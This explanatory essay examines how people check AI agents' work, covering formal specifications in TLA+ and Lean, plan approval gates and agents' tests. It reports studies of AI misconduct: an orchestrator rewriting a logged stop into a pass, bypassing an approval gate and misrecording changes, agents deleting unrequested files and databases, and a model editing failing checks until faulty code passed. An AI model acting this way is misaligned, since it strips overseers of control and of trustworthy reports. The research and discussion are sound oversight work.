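Models that weren't told about the Christmas catalogue might also all choose the email rule. Their agreement would be good evidence of how people usually use the word "duplicate", but it would reveal nothing about why this manager asked.

Disagreement can be more informative. One HumanEval+ problem asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but doesn't specify the answer when the word to rotate is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one of Dai and colleagues' languages required "false" for an empty word, while all ten in the other required "true". Either set alone would have looked settled, but comparing them showed that the description left the answer open. The system could then ask the person about that case, much as TiCoder does.

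### How often models write correct formal specifications

These checks matter less if AI models nearly always get the specification right. One test of this uses TLA+, a language for describing how the parts of a large system can interact. Amazon has used it to find design errors in its storage services. A parser checks the grammar of a TLA+ specification. A model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach, looking for violations of the listed properties.

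In June 2026, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues reported results from 30 models in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* The main test covered the 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models wrote or completed 26 specifications from descriptions in ordinary language, with four styles of prompt. With the prompt style that did best on each check, 26.6% of the results passed the parser and 8.6% passed the model checker.

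Those figures don't apply to the strongest commercial models. Bisharat and colleagues tested five proprietary models with only one style of prompt. GPT-5 did best: all 26 of its specifications passed the parser, and seven passed the model checker. Open-weight models scored zero on model checking with the other three styles of prompt, but mostly because of faults in the test's set-up, such as files the checker couldn't find, so the zeros are poor evidence of what those models could do.

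*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) warns that checking a specification for syntax and type errors can't establish that it matches the user's intent. All of GPT-5's specifications were grammatical, but only about a quarter passed even the model checker.

A larger test in October included a newer model. In *ALIAS* (2026), Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues gave models 111 TLA+ tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 28% of them and GPT-5 passed 9%. Both are older than the models that did best in SWE-Clar, the benchmark of freelance jobs.

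These scores probably understate what the models got right. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the checker required at least one exact name that the description never mentioned. For example, one description said that no process may leave a barrier before the others have arrived, but the checker required a property called "BarrierProperty". A model that wrote the right property under another name would fail. The test could also be too lenient, since the model writes the properties as well as the system, and a property that is always true would pass.

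Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues therefore added a grade that ignores names and compares the behaviour allowed by the model's specification with that allowed by a reference written by a person. It tests whether each specification allows everything the other does. This catches specifications that are too loose or too strict, but only because an expert has already written a correct one.

A specification can also be checked against existing code. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that uses Claude Code to write TLA+ models of software from its source code, and its developers have used it to check 48 open-source systems. If the software does something the model rules out, the two don't match. This tests whether the model describes the code accurately, but the code may not do what its users wanted. For a new mailing list, the manager has neither code nor an expert's specification to compare with,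 so the agent would have to show her some customers and ask which of them should get a catalogue.

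## Checking theorem statements when machines write the proofs

Mathematicians have gone further than programmers in letting a computer check a model's work against a formal specification. Here the specification is the statement of a theorem, and the work is its proof. A program called a proof assistant can verify the proof, but somebody still has to judge whether the statement matches what mathematicians meant.

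### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant and programming language in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs. Its core, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier results and a few basic assumptions, or axioms. Many projects build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proofs that human experts have checked. Lean recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so careful projects also run a second, independently written kernel.

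Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, explains the limits of this guarantee in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that covers all "natural numbers" a, b and c. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject only an attempted proof.

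A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous when it makes the theorem easier to prove than when it makes the theorem false, because every attempted proof of a false theorem will fail. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and mathematicians have long asked whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose a model writes the definition but forgets the word "smaller", so each number counts as its own divisor. For any number n above 1, the sum then includes both n and 1, so it is at least n + 1 and n cannot be perfect. Lean would accept a very short proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect under this definition. A reader could catch the mistake by trying the definition on 6.

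### The wrong version of an Erdős problem

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, gave the company's system, Aristotle, problem 124 from a website that collects the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Aristotle found a solution and wrote it in Lean within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the Lean statement was faithful to the problem on the web page, and somewhat stronger.

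In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Buzzard first responded that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm the statement. He also noted that the proof was very short, which is unlikely for an interesting open problem. About two and a half hours later, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Erdős asked the harder one in a 1996 paper with three other mathematicians and the easier one in two problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Bloom compared to a competition problem, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

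Terence Tao, another mathematician, identified the difference in a comment quoted on Hacker News. Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of two of the three papers, and without that hypothesis the answer followed from a known result, Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, if an increasing list of whole numbers starts at 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of those before it, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, then every positive whole number is a sum of different numbers from the list. Nobody had noticed that the criterion settled the easier version until Aristotle found a proof.

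Comparing the Lean code with the web page would not have revealed this, because the web page had the easier version too. Noticing it took somebody who knew the problem's history. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him.

A Lean proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

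Clear labels help. On Reservoir, a site that lists Lean packages, the description of a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture states that the result is weaker than the version set by a benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

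In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model took 11 days to write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. They also commented on priorities. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives the example "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", from which the agents learned which piece of theory to build next.

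The agents wrote the statements of about 29,500 intermediate theorems themselves. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones. One false lemma got past a reviewer that had argued a case in general terms. Another agent then worked through that case and found a counterexample.

Nobody has to read these intermediate statements to trust the final theorem. The agents can't prove a statement that is false, and they can't complete the proof with one that is too weak. Many of their versions of famous results, such as Ribet's theorem, cover only the special cases that this proof needs. That matters to a mathematician who wants to cite Ribet's theorem, but it can't weaken the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

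Anthropic used a tool called comparator to check the final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to comparator's documentation on Reservoir, the user provides one file with the trusted statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Anthropic's trusted file relied only on Mathlib. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in that file, and a second kernel also accepted the proof. Anthropic also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem from that statement. A person who trusts Mathlib and these tools therefore has to read about one line instead of the proof's 13 million lines.

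Running the check was harder than reading the statement. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who trust the result will rely on someone else's check.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Their proof was one-seventh the length of the first.

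The second team had less direction during the run, but Anthropic gave it far more help at the start: the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones to prove, the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The first team had written its own intermediate statements. The comparison therefore shows how much faster agents can work from a detailed specification, but it can't separate the specification's effect from those of a newer model and a larger team.

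### A short statement with thousands of lines behind it

The other large project of 2026 needed much more reading. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of them was complete. It contains 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long.

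Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of the theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the initial blueprint that the team gave the agents and lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics.

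| | Fermat, August | Fermat, November | Finite simple groups, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 2 million | 43.1 million |
| What people gave the agents | The goal and comments on priorities | 60 statements, definitions, a one-sentence route and 47 proved lemmas | A blueprint and direction during the work |
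| What a person must read to trust the statement, given Mathlib | About one line | About one line | About 5,600 lines |

The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the most serious was a false claim in a 1986 proof. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to find a way around it. Lean is good at exposing errors of this kind because a proof that relies on a false claim won't pass. An error in the definition of a sporadic group is different because it changes what the theorem means.

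*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presents a human-written Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups that fits on a slide. The theorem is that a finite simple group is cyclic of prime order, belongs to another family, or is sporadic. But a reader also has to know how each of these terms is defined in Lean. Buzzard found that the file with Axiom's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

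Buzzard considers the proof by Axiom's agents the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the agents had incorrectly defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would probably have been missing from the list. The theorem would then have been false, and they could not have proved it.

This reasoning catches definitions that leave groups out, but not ones that include too many. If "sporadic" accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivial, like the faulty one about perfect numbers. That error seems unlikely, because some agent would probably have found the shortcut before the proof reached 43 million lines. A single extra group on the list would be much harder to notice, because the theorem would still be true.

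One way to find such errors is to define the same groups independently. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, not including the Monster, and proves the size and simplicity of each. If somebody proved that Axiom's version of one of these groups matched Höhn's, a reader would have good reason to trust Axiom's definition without checking it line by line.

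Some statements take even more reading to check than this one. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

### Why ordinary specifications are harder to check

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is close to ideal for checking. It is short, many people can read it, and its meaning hasn't changed since Fermat wrote it down around 1637. Mathlib already defines every term. The classification of finite simple groups needs far more definitions, but experts have studied these groups for decades and know many facts that must follow from correct definitions.

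Even in mathematics, definitions can be less settled than they look. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a project by researchers at Tsinghua and Warwick that is working towards the same classification from the original literature. Those sources differ in their notation, definitions and unstated conditions. The system resolved a conflict between definitions in two classic texts. When a passage is doubtful, it stops and refers the passage to a person.

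Mathematicians can compare the code with published texts, whereas the marketing manager has no such text to compare with the nine-line specification. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry, in which permanent tags link every Lean declaration to the original text. An expert can look up a definition and read the two versions side by side.

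The nine lines of her specification are shorter than most theorem statements, but "mark the others inactive" depends on what every other program in the firm does with inactive customers. Nobody has collected and checked those meanings the way mathematicians have for Mathlib. She is also the only person likely to read the specification closely, whereas a forum of specialists questioned the statement of problem 124 the same morning.

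Trying to carry out a faulty specification may not expose the fault either. Agents can't prove a false theorem, so a mistake like the one about zero stops the work. But an agent can easily build a mailing list that sends Maria Keller two catalogues and drops Tom from the newsletter.

The manager's requirement also depends on facts outside the specification, a distinction Jackson and Zave drew with their turnstile example. Even a formal proof that the program keeps one record per address could not establish that Maria has moved out of Mill Lane. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs no facts about the world, because the theorem is only about numbers.

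## Approving the plan and settling what it left open

A specification describes the finished mailing list, but an agent can produce that list in ways that do damage elsewhere. The marketing manager can notice this beforehand by reading the agent's plan. At an approval gate, she can correct a mistake in the plan with a sentence instead of repairing the damage later, and the agent gets her permission before it acts.

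### What to look for in a plan

Suppose the agent proposes these five steps, all of which are compatible with the nine-line specification.

| Step | What the manager should notice |
|---|---|
| 1. Back up the customer table, replacing last month's backup | Nobody can recover last month's backup afterwards |
| 2. Rewrite every address in a standard form | The specification covers comparing addresses, not changing them |
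| 3. In each household, keep the record with the latest order | This assumes that nobody has a second record at an old address |
| 4. Mark the other records inactive | This assumes that no other mailing skips inactive customers |
| 5. Email the finished list to the printer | She didn't ask for this, and she can't take an email back |

The irreversible steps are the easiest to find, because she can ask how the firm would undo each step. To judge the scope, she has to compare the plan with what she asked for. Unstated assumptions, such as the one about other mailings in step 4, are the hardest to spot.

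### Plans that looked right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people handle such plans. In a simulation, 248 people recruited online worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency.

About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while the rest had to accept it as written. Within each half, some participants supervised the execution, approving or correcting each action, and the others let the assistant run alone. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

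Three of the six plans were faulty. One request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one main step, so the assistant made only the purchase. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number. The plan for a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the assistant's available actions, and in the researchers' sample run the assistant requested the repair twice.

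The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Grade of the model's plan | Average grade when people could edit it | Trusted it, among people who couldn't edit | Correct result with no involvement | Correct result with involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% | 0% | 13% |
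| Credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 79–89% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the faulty plans and the good ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the credit card plan counted as faulty but usually led to the correct result. But the currency plan never led to the correct result unless somebody edited it, and at least 80% of people trusted it.

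The flaw in the currency plan was hard to spot because the plan's text covered both transactions. Readers could see it only if they remembered from the tutorial that each main step produces only one action. The problem with the manager's step 4 is similarly hard to see from its wording.

Editing helped with the currency plan, though few people fixed it. Editing also significantly lowered the grades of the television plan and all three good plans. For the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Participants deleted steps 394 times but split them only 126 times, although the currency plan needed splitting. They found the work more demanding and frustrating when they edited, and were less confident in the plans. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

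Supervising the execution was more useful for the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Without supervision, 3–6% of the results were correct, compared with 22–23% when people could intervene. Across the whole study, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-graded plan still ended in the wrong result. Averaged over all six tasks, though, none of the four groups got significantly more correct results than the others.

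A current model would write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, but that would also give people more good plans that they could make worse by editing. The participants were also working with invented bank accounts and trips, so someone who knows her own customers might make better edits.

In a smaller experiment on what makes people trust a plan, Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planning program that was always right. The rest came from GPT-4o and were right half the time. People trusted the conventional program far more. Even before they learned whether the plans worked, they rated it 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4o.

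Participants judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly when they saw only the plan, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers wrote the explanations, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about explanations that a model writes for its own plan. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment with programmers, inaccurate explanations made people more confident.

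When participants could have GPT-4o revise part of a plan, they trusted it somewhat more (4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.9) but judged fewer plans correctly (69%). Neither difference is statistically significant. If the pattern is real, asking for one correction could make the manager less careful about the other four steps, even though the same model wrote them.

### Nine features with a gate at every stage

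Participants in these experiments had no stake in the work. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) audited their own real projects, in which they had to approve every stage. Their workflow runs in Claude Code and has six stages: recording the decision, writing the specification, planning, listing the tasks, carrying them out and archiving the documents.

Claude works in three roles. An orchestrator runs the process, a reviewer checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and each executor carries out one task. An executor may change only the files listed in its task. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the round. If it finds a change that no task declared, it must stop.

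The audit covers nine features, or pieces of work, in seven projects. They include a Fortran program, two books and the paper itself. Five of the nine were finished, and the agents had completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

Review reports survive for 20 documents. For 15 of those, the reviewer reported at least one defect in the first version serious enough to block approval. In plans, these defects included steps with no way to check them, steps in an impossible order, and requirements that no step covered. Nobody established how many of the reported defects were real. The manager could still quickly check the plan for uncovered requirements by looking for a step that carries out each line of her specification.

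The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of its 247 checks and stopped work in four.

| Who or what made the change | Checks | Work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Software that synchronises files with the cloud | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, acting outside any task, usually at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt some files | 1 | 0 |
| An executor that ran an extra syntax check | 1 | 1 |

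The executors mostly kept to their lists of files but broke other rules. On one feature, an executor rewrote code nobody had asked it to change and deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation.

The orchestrator was the weak point because it ran the check, judged the result and decided whether to stop. In one case it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script targeted the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the orchestrator carried on and checked the next block four minutes later. Elsewhere it recorded undeclared changes as declared, or took a new inventory that treated them as part of the starting point, so the 11 flagged checks are an undercount. Abdo and Brom didn't count the other cases because deciding which changes qualified would have required a second person's judgement.

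The orchestrator also bypassed an approval gate. It asked the authors whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to executors within two minutes, without asking the authors. They later ordered it to reverse the replacement.

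Nearly all the controls in this workflow are instructions to the same model they are supposed to restrain. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the check instead and impose a stop that the model can't ignore or rewrite. They haven't tested this, but they cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents exceeded limits written only in their prompts. One agent worked for 67 rounds when its limit was 30.

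Even a recorded approval may not come from a person. Abdo and Brom also cite *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of a startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. For 71 of 263 changes, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

The audit has serious limits. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and they had Claude Code analyse logs it had written. They also had no comparison group without gates, so they can't tell whether the gates or the file lists kept the executors in bounds. The evidence about the orchestrator is stronger, because one documented attempt to rewrite a stop shows that this can happen.

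### When the plan is silent

A plan can describe everything the agent should do without mentioning what it must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obviously rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the two and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding agents in the example deleted the passwords.

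Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 such scenarios, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. An action counted as out of scope if the user hadn't authorised it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read sensitive files. The table shows how often Claude Code went out of scope with three models.

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
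| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

All three increases are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand, and the 21.1% figure fell to 6.6% on a second run. They also built a larger set of 500 scenarios that varied the wording, the number of files and other details at the same time. In that set, GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of the scenarios that set no limits and in about 12% of those with explicit ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the agent evidently doesn't always respect an explicit limit.

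The scoring, done by a program, was also imperfect. When people reviewed 50 of the runs, they agreed with the program on 19 of the 25 it had marked as out of scope.

The choice of agent program made a much bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of the 500 scenarios in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Across the three models, OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, 75% compared with 70%, so the extra caution did not appear to reduce completion.

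Qu and colleagues ran the agents without a permission gate, so the Claude Code figures don't apply to someone who approves each action. The figures are more relevant to experienced users, who let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions.

A follow-up by the same group, *SNARE* (2026), found out-of-scope actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. The researchers designed those tasks to provoke such actions, which are presumably rarer in ordinary work but do happen there. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that in 2026 erased a company's live database and the backup stored beside it.

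The manager could therefore add a line about limits before she approves the plan: "Change only the `status` column, save the list as a new file, and ask me before doing anything else." This would rule out steps 1, 2 and 5 as written. It would not protect Tom's newsletter, because the damage there comes from changes to the `status` column, which the line allows.

### When requirements change halfway

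Suppose that while the agent is working, the manager remembers that some couples order separately. She types, "If both people in a household ordered this year, send them one each." The agent can change the program in a minute. But line 7 of the specification still requires that no two active records share a home address, so a correct list would now fail. Lines 2 and 5 are also out of date.

Leaving those lines unchanged would be specification decay, and a later agent may well follow the outdated text. Abdo and Brom report that Xu and Wu (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 320 times on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Without a correction, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

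In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope when requirements arrive in pieces. They took 75 tasks from existing software benchmarks and gave the full requirements to a simulated user modelled on a common kind of user in real coding sessions. This user opens with a short, vague request and approves the agent's plan even if it is incomplete. Once the agent has written some code, the user inspects it and raises one problem at a time.

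Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 27% when it had to work with this user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%, and its average cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

The plans varied greatly. For one request about matching authors in a library catalogue, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 for covering the user's hidden goals, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. A user who didn't read the plans closely could have approved either.

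Raghavendra and colleagues had a model classify the failures. Forgotten requirements made up about a third of the labels, and technical bugs made up about another third. Agents also broke things that had worked. In one task, the user asked for a setting to fall back to a simpler behaviour when a certain value was missing. The agent added this, then undid it while handling later requests. Adding a line and a test to a specification for each new request might have caught the mistake, but the experiment didn't try this.

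The simulated user had every requirement from the start but mentioned some of them late, so the benchmark doesn't quite test a change of mind. The user never mentioned some other requirements, and these omissions account for about 12% of the failure labels. Late disclosure explains only part of the drop, since Opus 4.8 still solved only 29% of the tasks with a more forthcoming simulated user.

*SWE-Together* (2026) stays closer to real behaviour. Its 109 tasks come from recorded sessions, and the simulated user keeps the original person's aims and raises points in the same order. The benchmark also measures how much correcting the user has to do, which matters because two agents can deliver the same program while one takes far more of the manager's time.

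People sometimes bypass the agent and change the work themselves. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests this by having a simulated user edit the code in a way that conflicts with the task. Abdo and Brom edited a book chapter online while an executor was working on it, and the orchestrator's check missed the edit because the executor's task had listed that chapter among the files it would change. Real sessions are more complicated because people also switch between kinds of task, as *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) points out.

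These benchmarks measure whether agents keep up with a change, but leave open who should amend the specification. The agent is well placed to draft the amendment because it can find every line and test that the manager's one sentence affects. The manager should approve the new wording of lines 2, 5 and 7, since they determine who gets a catalogue. The agent can revise its own methods, such as the order in which it processes records, without her approval. An amendment that deleted records would also need the accounts department's approval.

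Abdo and Brom's workflow had no procedure for changes in the middle of a round, so some changes they had requested themselves showed up as undeclared. They propose turning each request into an amendment task for the person to approve, after which the check would treat the change as declared. In some features, the orchestrator had already improvised numbered amendments, which Abdo and Brom approved, but nobody has tested whether a formal procedure would work better. The replaced figures suggest that the agent should also show the old and new wording side by side, so that a vague reply isn't mistaken for consent.

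### Whether separate planning is becoming obsolete

Many coding tools have a "plan mode", in which the agent discusses and writes a plan before it changes anything. *Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) argues that this stage is losing its purpose. Nadeem had built a coding app, Nuanced, on the opposite belief. It raised decisions for the user to make, wrote a lasting plan, then built the software from it. Early users had little interest in the long document. Nadeem's team added a guided tour of it, but that only gave people more to read.

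Nadeem says a plan mode is meant to give the agent precise enough instructions and to help people understand what they are building. Nadeem thinks better models are rapidly making the first purpose unnecessary, while the second matters more than ever. But a separate plan is a poor way to achieve the second, because people usually work out what they want by trying something, seeing the result and changing their minds. Running several agents at once makes the problem worse.

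The benchmark results only partly support Nadeem on instructions. In SWE-INTERACT, plans from some of the best models covered over 80% of the hidden goals after a vague request, so agents need less explanation than they used to. Yet the same models solved about twice as many tasks when given the full requirements in writing. Those requirements came from people, however, and a plan the model writes for itself may help much less.

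Nadeem also argues that each decision a model can make reliably is one fewer to raise with the user. This applies to decisions people keep because their judgment is better than the model's, such as how to compare two addresses, but the agent still needs permission for actions such as emailing customers' addresses to a printer.

Nadeem's complaint that plans inform people poorly has better support. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted faulty plans as readily as good ones, and many of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed didn't read specifications in full. Nadeem's own evidence is weaker, since it comes from one failed product and includes no figures. Users may have disliked the length and style of Nuanced's documents more than the idea of planning first.

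He and colleagues suggest an alternative that fits Nadeem's view of how people think. The agent would first carry out the plan in a simulation, and the person would look at the plan alongside its results before deciding whether to step in. For the mailing list, the agent could work on a copy of the customer table and show the manager the resulting list, where Maria Keller's name appears twice.

A trial run can't replace every gate. The agent wouldn't learn from the copy that Tom had lost his newsletter unless it also tried out the next newsletter there. It also can't rehearse emailing the printer. The manager might reasonably let it work through the first four steps on a copy without asking her anything, then have it stop before the fifth and tell her in one sentence what it is about to send and to whom.

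## Judging the finished work

When the agent stops before emailing the printer, the marketing manager has to judge both whether the list meets the specification and whether it does what she wanted.

### Passing the wrong list

Under the nine-line specification, Maria Keller gets a second catalogue at Mill Lane, probably an old address. Suppose a more perceptive agent kept only her newer record, at Station Road. Line 7 requires that no two active records share a home address, and line 8 requires every home address on the old list to be on the new one.

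| Finished list | Line 7 | Line 8 | What the manager wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria at both addresses | Pass | Pass | No |
| Maria at Station Road only | Pass | Fail | Yes |

The second list fails because nobody at Mill Lane gets a catalogue any more. The wrong list therefore meets the criteria and the right one doesn't, so an agent that kept working until every test passed would turn the right list into the wrong one. The manager would be unlikely to spot the fault by reading line 8, because it looks like a sensible precaution against losing customers.

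Published coding scores mostly concern the first question. *SLR-Eval* (2026) lists the 26 public coding benchmarks that six AI companies reported with their main models in the year to October 2026. Of these, 24 fix the required behaviour in advance, and none has public documentation of tasks that involve judging whether that behaviour is right.

Agents also get much clearer signals about the first question. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software, where a wrong field name triggered an error message but a poor business decision usually didn't. The agent almost always reported success. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards should be kept in a fridge, and wrote working code based on that rule.

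### When the checker shares the mistake

Checking is less useful if one model writes the specification, the code and the tests. Suppose the model misreads a request with probability *p*. With probability *s*, the checker shares the misreading, so the faulty work looks right. If the checker doesn't share it, it still misses the problem with probability *q*. The share of all requests that end in an undetected misreading is

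p(s + (1 − s)q)

The table uses a *p* of 10% and a *q* of 5%.

| Misreadings the checker shares | Calculation | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% × 1 | 10% |
| Half | 10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 5%) | 5.25% |
| None | 10% × 5% | 0.5% |

If the checker shares half the misreadings, making it perfectly careful (*q* = 0) lowers the undetected share only from 5.25% to 5%. Reducing the proportion of misreadings it shares from half to a quarter instead lowers the undetected share to about 2.9%.

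Even a different model would share any misreading in the specification if it saw nothing else.

The code can also mislead whoever writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for short exercises, kept the faulty ones, and asked for tests. When a model wrote tests after the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Asking the models to reason step by step first made no difference.

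Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect and mostly used small models. The percentages therefore don't describe ordinary work with a strong agent. The experiment also can't separate *s* from *q*, because a test may miss a fault through a shared misunderstanding or by not trying the right input.

Stronger models have the same weakness. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a requirement in ordinary language and code that was supposed to meet it. The agents had to write checks that would accept any program that met the requirement and reject those that violated it. The instructions told them to treat the requirement as the standard but didn't say whether the code met it. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers compared results with correct code and with faulty code.

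| Agent's model | Caught the violation: correct code shown → faulty code shown | Rejected the correct program | Judged every program correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

When Claude Opus 5's checks rejected the faulty code, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol usually concluded that the code was wrong, so it still caught most violations, but its checks also included conditions that weren't in the requirement. For the mailing list, an agent like Claude Opus 5 might see Maria's name twice, look at its own program, and decide that sending her two catalogues must be correct.

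### How much agents' tests catch

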